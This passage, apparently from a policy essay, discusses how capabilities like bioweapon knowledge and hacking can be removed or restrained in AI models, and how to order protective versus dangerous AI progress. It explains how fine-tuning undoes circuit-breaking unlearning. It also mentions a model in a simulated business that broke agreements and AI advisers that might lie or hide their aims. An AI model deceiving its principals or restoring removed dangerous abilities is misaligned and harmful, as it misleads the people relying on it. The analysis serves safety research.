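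Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also make the model actively worse at the unwanted subject while it learns everything else. Ordinary training changes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction that reduces the model's prediction error $L$ fastest. DETER mixes such steps, on text the developer wants to keep, with steps in the opposite direction on unwanted text:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{keep}}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{unwanted}}(\theta).$$

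Here $\eta$ and $\lambda$ set the sizes of the steps. Stronger suppression makes the subject harder to restore, but can also make the model worse at what it should know. In a one-billion-parameter model, restoring medical knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text with suppression as with filtering alone.

These experiments all used small models, so they don't show whether a model hundreds of times larger could infer some of the missing facts.

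Filtering also fails if somebody gives the model the missing facts. When O'Brien and colleagues showed their filtered models a relevant passage, the models answered questions about it well. Someone who already has the passage gains less from the model than someone who needs it to supply the facts, but the model could still explain the passage to a beginner.

The main drawback for biological defence is that filtering removes knowledge by subject, regardless of how it would be used. People who design vaccines need much of the same knowledge as people who design pathogens. A filtered model might be just as good at negotiation and forecasting but less useful in an outbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could give trusted users a version connected to a database of the missing facts.

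### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering has to happen before training, and retraining a large model whenever someone notices a new danger would be very expensive. Unlearning, which removes knowledge from a finished model, is much cheaper. One of the best methods, circuit breaking, trains the model further until it processes dangerous text in a scrambled way and other text as before.

Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering until O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons. The protection from circuit breaking then quickly disappeared, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. This is probably because unlearning methods such as circuit breaking mostly hide knowledge rather than erase it.

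Unlearning is still useful for closed models, whose users can't change the parameters. It also makes up for a weakness of filtering, because models with circuit breaking failed to answer dangerous questions even when given a passage containing the answer. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection overall, but nothing the researchers tried stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

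O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false facts about biology. This often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because it made them better at guessing.

### Narrow models

A developer can also use a narrow model instead of a general-purpose one. Where a narrow model is good enough, it separates helpful capabilities from dangerous ones better than any filter. The system that finds missile sites in satellite images and the program that sorts signals from nuclear-test sensors were not trained to write software, so improving them does not advance hacking capabilities.

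But narrow models are often not good enough, especially for negotiation. CICERO could negotiate only in Diplomacy, and today's best AI negotiators are general-purpose models that can also write code. Even in computer security, Microsoft's specialised MAI-Cyber-1-Flash handles about 90% of routine scanning for flaws and passes the hardest 10% to a general model, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

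Narrow models can also be dangerous within their own field. The synthetic virus that a Stanford team reported in August 2026 came from a specialised model, not a chatbot. Because of this kind of risk, some developers of biological models filter their training data too. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi, and that the makers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins.

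### Why hacking is harder to remove

The best real-world test so far is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI launched in October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Moonshot's earlier K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of domains. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during this training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

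Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without these cuts. Its test gives a model the source code of real software, such as the Linux kernel, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model has three attempts to make the software run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

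| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

Most of the improvement over K3 remained despite the cuts. The score rose by 57 points without them and 47.5 with them, about a sixth less. This may understate their effect, because gains are harder to make near 100%. Measured by how many times the odds of success doubled, the cuts reduced the improvement by about a quarter, from 4.3 doublings to 3.1. Filtering from the beginning might have removed more, since Moonshot started with a model that had probably already learned a good deal about security.

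The model scored below DeepSeek's on this test, but would have beaten it without the cuts. Moonshot says it doesn't want open models to extend the limits of AI hacking, and argues that open access helps people check old code that rarely gets a security review. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the released model was about as good as Anthropic's June model at attacking three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before, though neither model finished AISI's hardest network.

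Hacking ability is probably harder to remove than biological knowledge because it depends on the same general understanding of programs that a model needs to repair them. The biological knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues removed consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their filter removes text on a related subject, whereas an ideal filter would remove whatever text improves the dangerous ability. For hacking, that would include a great deal of text about ordinary programming.

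Hacking ability is also easier to restore to a model than biological knowledge. Restoring biological knowledge requires the right documents, whereas a good programming model can practise hacking on test computers, where a program checks every attempt.

Kimi K3 shows that a model's hacking ability can lag behind its programming ability for a while. K3 did well on general tests, but *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% in a joint British and American government assessment of hacking ability, compared with an average of 76.2% for top US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about hacking.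 This explanation is unproven. Moonshot's models also improved quickly at hacking, and three months later K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many of the company's hacking tasks as K3 had.

### When helpful capabilities do harm

Mediators and manipulators both need to predict how people will react. The Habermas Machine uses such predictions to find a statement that a whole group can support. An operator could use the same predictions to produce propaganda, by having the system select the draft most likely to make people accept a policy the operator had already chosen.

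Commitment tools can help extortionists because a threat has much the same structure as a promise. Suppose Ann can do a job that is worth $50 to Ben and costs her $10. She asks for $30 in advance, but once she has the money she would save $10 by not doing the job, so Ben refuses to pay. Now suppose Ann can spend $10 to do $50 of damage to Ben, and demands $30 not to. If Ben refuses, carrying out the threat would cost her $10 and gain her nothing, so he can ignore it.

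A tool that binds Ann to her word makes both the promise and the threat believable. The promise leaves each of them $20 better off, while the threat takes $30 from Ben. Ben could protect himself by binding himself never to pay, but only if he does so before Ann commits. If both commit at the same time, Ann carries out the threat and they lose a total of $60. A safer tool would enforce only commitments that both parties had signed, since Ben would sign the promise but not the threat.

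Members of a cartel, like countries in an arms treaty, each gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so they all want a way to check on each other. A confidential monitoring tool could let companies do this without leaving evidence for a court. People planning a coup have to find others who would join before anyone reports them, and software that matched people by their private wishes could help.

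### Coordination tools that favour defence

Forethought takes these dangers seriously but thinks the world will need some coordination tools to handle advanced AI safely, because competition otherwise pushes developers to race. It also expects other people to build such tools anyway, with less care. It has sketched six that it hopes can favour defence, roughly in order from the most achievable to the least:

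| Tool | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Interview up to 300 people privately and revise a proposal until they can accept it | People may lie or try to manipulate the AI |
| Automated negotiation | Give each party an AI delegate and put a neutral mediator between them | High-stakes talks need better security than exists today |
| Cheap arbitration | Settle contract disputes quickly | Evidence about real events often conflicts |
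| Background networking | Introduce people who could trade or work together | Open data invite surveillance, and secret data allow collusion |
| Democratic oversight | Compare an institution's internal records with its public claims | The institution may falsify its records |
| Confidential monitoring | Check that a party is keeping a deal without revealing its secrets | The AI must be extremely reliable and hard to fool |

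Openness is the most convincing safeguard. If everyone in a group can see how a facilitation tool reached its proposal, it is hard for one member to manipulate the result, and conspirators have little use for a tool whose reasoning is public. Forethought considers the potential for misuse low in this case, which seems right.

The oversight tool also favours defence, because it helps the public check powerful institutions. In Britain, the Post Office's Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions, and a tool that compared internal records with public statements might have exposed the problem sooner. Existing oversight bodies could use a simple version now. A stronger version would need access to more records, which would require new laws that institutions would probably resist.

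For arbitration, Forethought proposes that both sides agree to the system in advance, auditors check a sample of decisions, and either side can pay for a human review. Anyone who submits fake evidence would get a small penalty. These safeguards should work well for disputes about online services, where most of the evidence is digital, but less well when witnesses disagree about what happened.

A neutral mediator can use information that neither party would show the other, but it can't always give them a reason to be honest. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary system can achieve every worthwhile trade unless an outsider subsidises it. Suppose the lowest price a seller would accept and the highest a buyer would pay are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The best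 possible system lets them trade only if the buyer's figure is at least $25 higher. It loses 44% of the worthwhile trades but keeps 84% of the total gain, because the lost trades are the least valuable ones. Better AI doesn't remove this limit, though negotiating repeatedly gives a party a reason to build a reputation for honesty.

Forethought also proposes software that looks for weaknesses in constitutions and company rules. If only a few people have this software, they can exploit the weaknesses they find. Wide access is a safeguard because it lets others find and repair them. As with software flaws, this works only if repairs keep up, and amending a constitution usually takes much longer than patching a program. Wide access is also not guaranteed, because some coordination tools may need a lot of computing power, which favours rich users.

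Confidential monitoring is the hardest tool to make safe. Arms treaties and agreements between AI developers may depend on it, but cartels would want to use it too, and openness can't stop them because the tool has to keep secrets. One partial solution is to build it for a single agreement at a time. A cartel would get much less use from an inspector that answers a few fixed questions about missiles than from a general service for checking secret deals.

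All these tools also depend on the AI inside them. Someone who tampers with a mediator could favour one side in thousands of negotiations, and tools built on the same model would share its flaws. Operators could run a different model in parallel and investigate when their outputs differ, but this would miss any mistake that both models make.

Forethought considers it an open question which coordination tools do more good than harm. The case is fairly strong for facilitation and oversight tools, because they can work in the open, but much weaker for general-purpose confidential tools.

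### Does every useful application speed up AI?

A different worry is that building any useful AI application brings forward AI powerful enough to transform the world, leaving people less time to prepare. Forethought replies that some applications, such as automated negotiation tools, are peripheral to core AI progress. They might speed AI up by adding to the hype and attracting investment, but they would also slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small.

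Forethought accepts that other applications could have larger effects. For example, tools that automate research in one field may help automate it in others. In such cases, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the application sooner against the benefit of more time to prepare.

A small spillover would not cancel a large gain in protection. In the original exposure-window example, the risk of catastrophe was 5.8% over 18 months. If a project brought the protection forward by three months but also sped up AI enough to bring the danger forward by a week, the risk would still fall to 5.0%. The project would increase the risk only if it brought the danger forward by more than three months. The example leaves out the risks of advanced AI itself, for which the lost week might matter more.

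The size of the spillover probably depends on how developers build the tool. Giving an existing model better documents, a good interface and secure storage does not improve its hacking. Training a model to plan for months, detect deception and keep track of several parties' aims could, because an AI agent attacking a network could use the same skills. If most of what models do depends on a single general ability, such training could have large side effects. Forethought's reply is therefore convincing for negotiation software built on existing models, but less so for new training in long-term planning.

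Market forces can also limit what a project achieves. If a company would have built the same tool six months later, the project gains at most six months. Forethought thinks even a short gain can be valuable if it comes at a crucial time. It also thinks projects can last longer where the market offers little reward or the work needs slow human input. Arms verification fits both descriptions.

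## How should the gap shape safety priorities?

When protective capabilities lag behind dangerous ones, people can speed up the protective ones, delay the dangerous ones, or let defenders use a powerful model before attackers have one as good. Anthropic tried the last two in 2026. Defenders with early access found far more software flaws than anyone could repair in the time available, and Anthropic's delay in training a new model probably postponed dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

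### Who can change the order

| Means | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Better data and tests for protective tasks | Researchers, charities, agencies with useful records | Good results may be hard to define |
| A reserved share of computing power | AI companies, governments | Paying customers want the same chips |
| Prizes and advance purchase commitments | Governments, foundations | Somebody has to judge whether the product works |
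| Help with adoption | The institutions themselves, software suppliers | Trust and procurement take time |
| Differential access for defenders | AI companies, governments | It lasts only until attackers get a similar model |
| Limits on specific capabilities | Governments, or a company for its own models | Helpful skills may disappear too |
| Slowing development as a whole | Governments, or the leading companies together | Competitors may carry on |

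People can create better data and tests without an AI company's permission. Forethought suggests that people who want AI to help others avoid big decision-making mistakes could collect examples of past mistakes. Researchers could share their working notes and conversations as well as finished papers, so that models can learn how research is done. Tests may help even more, because developers tend to improve whatever a benchmark measures. Forethought thinks a prize for better benchmarks might sometimes achieve more than collecting data directly.

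Software built around existing models can also be worth the effort, even if the next generation of models makes it obsolete. If a crisis comes before those models do, an improvement like the one from PieArena's planning aid could matter a lot.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy something that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a treaty-monitoring tool would cost $50 million to develop, has a 50% chance of working, and would earn $30 million if it did. A company would expect only $15 million in income and wouldn't build it. If governments promise another $80 million for a working tool, the expected income rises to $55 million. The governments pay nothing if the tool fails.

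The difficulty is deciding what counts as working. A funder who had paid for every software patch that passed PatchBench's simple checks would have bought many that didn't work. A badly designed prize for negotiation tools could be worse, since it might reward systems just for getting people to sign agreements.

Computing power will matter more as AI takes over research. If automation made a laboratory's research ten times as productive, a tenth of its computing power, reserved for protective research, could do as much research as the whole laboratory does now. Company leaders decide today how much to reserve, although a government could make reserving a share a condition of its contracts.

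Help with adopting coordination tools can begin before models are capable enough to run them. An organisation can design the interface, decide who may see confidential records and build a reputation for reliability in advance. If a foreign ministry waits for a perfect negotiation tool before starting this work, the time the work takes will be added to the period in which it is exposed to dangerous capabilities.

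### Nine weeks for defenders

Differential access means giving a powerful capability to defenders earlier or more fully than to everyone else. A developer can offer a low-risk capability to anyone who wants it, restrict a riskier one to vetted users, or limit the most dangerous ones to a handful of organisations. The stricter the rule, the fewer defenders benefit, so it makes sense to start with those whose repairs protect many other people.

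Anthropic took roughly this approach with Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, named eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations on top of the free use of the model.

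On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-level model, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

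The first partners therefore had nine weeks before the public release, and the June recruits had one week at most. Researchers usually wait 90 days after finding a flaw before publishing it, so even nine weeks was shorter than one normal cycle of reporting and repair.

But the public did not get everything the partners had. Fable 5's safeguards pass suspicious requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic figures in CMOtech UK. The low rate shows that the safeguards rarely get in ordinary users' way, but it is little evidence of whether a determined attacker can get around them.

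A better measure of the head start is the time until anyone could download a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached about the same level between six and seven months after Glasswing began. So defenders had about half a year before attackers could run a similar model on their own computers, provided Fable 5's safeguards held.

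They used that time very unevenly. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had told them about. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies using its Claude Security product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

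The open-source figure dates from before the maintainers had had their full 90 days, but the backlog of unrepaired flaws has since grown. Differential access therefore seems to work best for organisations that can repair the flaws they find. Another model that finds flaws may be a burden for volunteers.

This suggests spending more on checking and patching. Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in model use was 25 times its direct donations, though that comparison is a little unfair because partners can also use the model to write patches. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them, which seems right.

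Governments can control access too, but may do it crudely. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-June the US government banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, citing security concerns, and relaxed the controls about two weeks later. Nationality is a poor way to tell defenders from attackers, since the organisations that had just joined Glasswing came from more than 15 countries.

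In October, Anthropic replaced the one-off arrangement with three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks, covering its newest models as well. A permanent system lets defenders who have already passed the checks start work on the day a new model is ready. It would help much less in biology, because earlier access to a model doesn't provide the factories needed to make vaccines.

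### What a six-week delay achieved

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI developers should slow down without stopping. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the passage that attracted the most attention. In it, Amodei says that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He calls this very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

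The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, disagrees. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is presumably small mainly because research continues during the delay, so staff can improve training methods and existing models, then start the delayed run with those improvements.

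Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland's model treats these as more effective than the training delay:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
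| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each new model, whereas Anthropic delayed only one training run. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. A 60-day wait postponed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They think even the longer delay is far short of the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. During each wait, researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

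These estimates are not independent, and Lifland says their ranges are wide. They are still useful for comparing measures, since an error in the assumed speed of AI progress would affect all of them.

Judging the training delay only by those 2 or 3 days would be unfair. Amodei's main stated reasons for it are better security for the model's weights (its parameters) and better alignment, meaning work to make a model reliably do what people intend. Six extra weeks of security work could be valuable regardless of when the next model arrives. If thieves copied the weights, they could run the model without its safeguards, and defenders would lose their head start.

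A general delay is a weak way to change the order of capabilities, though, because it postpones the AI arms inspector as well as the AI hacker. It shortens the exposure window only if some of the protection, such as installing patches or training officials, doesn't depend on new AI. In the earlier example with a 4% yearly hazard, even three days' less exposure would reduce the risk by only about 0.03 percentage points.

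### How much slowing down would be enough?

Lifland's answer is many years. The US lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks a long enough slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing.

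In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that countries should first build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers extinction a likely result of superintelligence on the current path. They expect a halt might have to last decades. They also argue, more modestly, that people who doubt this danger should still want the ability to stop.

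That argument has support inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow development, without specifying how much it should slow.

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, people would wait longer for its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour won't help much if the only safe choice is to stop.

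The comparison assumes that there is a cliff and that extra time on the road achieves nothing. The value of extra time depends partly on how many separate problems people have to solve. Suppose there is one problem, it has a 50% chance of being solved in time, and each extra decade halves the chance of failure. The chance of success rises to 75% after one extra decade and 87.5% after two, so the first decade helps twice as much as the second.

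If there are four such independent problems and all of them must be solved, the chance of success starts at about 6% and rises to 32% after one decade and 59% after two. The second decade helps slightly more than the first, and a delay of a few weeks raises the chance of success only half as much as it did with one problem. People who think that safe AI requires many things to go right therefore have a better reason to hold out for a long pause, while people worried mainly about being caught unprepared may find a few months very valuable.

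People who want a long pause and people who only want a waiting period that competitors also respect can achieve little without a way to check that everyone has slowed down. AI verification is an unusual priority because it would help both groups.

### Building tools or restricting capabilities

One of Forethought's arguments for building helpful tools is that many people can do it at once. Campaigns for new laws compete for a few politicians' attention, whereas a hundred teams can build a hundred tools in parallel. In March 2025, Forethought suggested that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on building such tools immediately, and that the share could eventually exceed half.

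The 30% is a judgement, and Forethought gives no calculation for it. The most serious difficulty is that companies may build the tools anyway, or better models may soon make the work trivial. AI forecasters, for example, improved so quickly that a charity that had spent a year building a general forecasting bot might have achieved very little.

Forethought responds that people should choose work the market neglects, and arms verification is an example. This makes the general argument fairly convincing, but it also means 30% is too many people if most of them work on tools that companies already want.

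MacAskill proposes helping some AI capabilities advance while restricting others. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* focuses on AI that can do AI research, because fully automating that research may make progress too fast for people to deal with any of its other effects. An international project would have a monopoly on the largest training runs aimed at this ability or at other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still develop other kinds of AI.

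Governments would also subsidise what MacAskill calls "artificial wisdom", which includes forecasting, policy advice, ethical deliberation and help finding agreements. They could use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments. A country might want its rivals to have some of these tools. If AI can find a treaty that benefits both the US and China, the US loses nothing when China has that AI too.

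Because very large training runs are expensive, only a few companies would need close supervision. Inspectors could test models at intervals during training or work inside the companies. The incentives also look better than under a total ban, since companies could still earn large profits and countries outside the project would have less reason to race.

Moonshot couldn't remove most of a model's hacking ability while keeping its programming ability. Removing its ability to improve AI would probably be at least as hard, because AI researchers spend much of the day programming. MacAskill replies that laws against financial fraud work without listing every kind of fraud. His reply addresses deliberate violations, but not a company that trains an ordinary programming model and finds that it is also good at AI research. He accepts that other people might restore a forbidden ability by further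 training, and that this could be too difficult to prevent.

The proposal has also become harder to carry out. OpenAI's researchers already hand many tasks to AI agents, so a strict rule would now take away tools they use every day. A waiting period for new models is a weaker version of the same idea, but it looks more achievable.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favours defensive acceleration, which means investing heavily in technologies that protect people. Forethought describes its own programme as a version of this focused on AI and existential risk. The approach appeals because a good defence works against any attacker, so nobody has to decide who can be trusted with AI, and the defence still works if a ban fails.

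Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some weapons, such as biological ones, appear much easier to make than to defend against. This is a strong objection to relying on vaccines alone, but defences can act earlier, for example by screening DNA orders. Defenders have a better chance in software because they own the code and can change it. Defensive acceleration is a sensible policy in both fields, though it does little about an AI system that its own developers can't control.

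### Alignment first

A government can't safely rely on an AI adviser that has aims of its own. An AI arms inspector that lies could start a war, and an AI negotiator that conceals its aims could arrange an agreement that neither side would accept if they understood it. The simulated vending businesses are a small example, since the model with the best results also broke agreements. On this view, people should make AI systems trustworthy before using them for anything important.

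The argument is very strong for powerful general-purpose advisers and weaker for simple tools. A program that searches satellite images for missile sites can be useful even if nobody has solved alignment, because a person can check the images it selects. Alignment alone also would not stop an attacker, because a model that faithfully does what its user wants is a more effective weapon for an attacker too.

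Forethought counts automated alignment research among the helpful applications worth speeding up, so it doesn't treat alignment and helpful applications as competing priorities. It thinks this research might turn alignment from a problem that nobody can solve in time into one that mainly needs enough computing power. Lifland doubts this. He doesn't expect anyone to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence within a year or two, even with AI doing much of the research.

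This disagreement affects how much to trust the other tools. If automated alignment research works, developers can give negotiation and planning tools more responsibility as models improve. If it doesn't, developers should keep these tools narrow and easy to check, even though that will make them less useful.

### Can anyone tell which technologies will help?

All of these priorities depend on predictions, and such predictions have a discouraging record. Bostrom once wanted to speed up superintelligence, but many people who share his concerns now want to delay it. Nielsen's doubts about the label "defensive" apply here too. Someone could reasonably conclude that differential development is mostly guesswork, and that the name makes it sound more important than it is.

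Forethought concedes that much of what people build around today's models could become obsolete, as earlier translation software did when deep learning arrived. It suggests aiming for benefits in the near future, which are easier to predict, or investing in things that will probably stay useful, such as good datasets.

Some choices require hardly any prediction. Anthropic and the maintainers already know that checking and patching flaws takes longer than finding them, so paying for more checking and patching responds to an observed problem. Scepticism about prediction is much more persuasive against projects whose value depends on what AI, governments and criminals will all be doing in five years. Even then, declining to choose leaves the order in which capabilities arrive to companies whose customers mostly want other things.

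### Ranking two projects

A rough calculation can at least show which predictions matter. Suppose a funder is choosing between an AI arms inspector and a tool that helps volunteers check and install software patches. The funder ranks them by how many months of exposure each removes per person-year of work.

Software flaws are already a danger. The funder's project would have the patch tool in use by month 12, rather than in month 24 with no special effort. But a security company is going to release a similar tool that will be in use in month 15 anyway, so the project removes only three months of exposure. It takes 10 person-years, so each person-year removes 0.3 months of exposure.

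No company plans to build the arms inspector. The danger it addresses arrives in month 30, but without the project the inspector would not be in use until month 48, a gap of 18 months. The project takes 20 person-years and brings the inspector forward to month 36, which removes 12 months of exposure. That is 0.6 months per person-year, twice as much as the patch tool. If the funder had ignored the security company, the patch tool would have scored 1.2 months per person-year and looked twice as good as the inspector.

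In general, if $g$ is the gap that would exist without the project, $s$ is how many months sooner the project delivers protection than anyone else would, and $E$ is the effort, the score is

$$\frac{\min(g,s)}{E}.$$

The smaller of the two numbers counts because a project can't remove exposure that was never going to happen. Suppose new tests show that the danger in the arms inspector's field will arrive later than expected, while the dates for the inspector stay the same:

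| Gap without the project | Exposure the inspector removes | Months removed per person-year |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 12 months | 0.60 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 0.60 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 0.30 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 0.15 |

The ranking reverses when the gap falls below six months, but a larger gap does not change it. If the danger arrived in month 12 and the gap grew to 36 months, the inspector project would still remove 12 months of the gap. So evidence that a gap is growing is not automatically a reason to spend more on closing it. The funder needs to know how much of the gap a project can remove, and measuring the gap precisely is most useful when it is small.

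Existing measurements may not be that precise. Errors in estimating how long people need for the test tasks can shift the measured gap between two domains by about five months. If the measured gap were 8 months, the true gap could be from 3 to 13 months, and the funder couldn't tell which project was better.

The score also gives equal weight to a month of exposure to software attacks and a month without arms inspection. The patch tool would rank higher if the risk of catastrophe were more than twice as high in the software case. It would also rank higher if the inspector were less than half as likely to work, which is quite possible because rival governments must agree to use it.

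Short timelines would count even more heavily against the inspector. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence could arrive early in 2028 without a slowdown, and advises most people without technical skills to work on slowing or pausing AI development within 6 to 12 months. An inspector ready in month 36, counting from December 2026, would arrive almost two years after Jurkovic's date. A funder who takes that possibility seriously could still pay for the parts a slowdown agreement would need first, such as a reliable way to find out what a data centre's chips are being used for.
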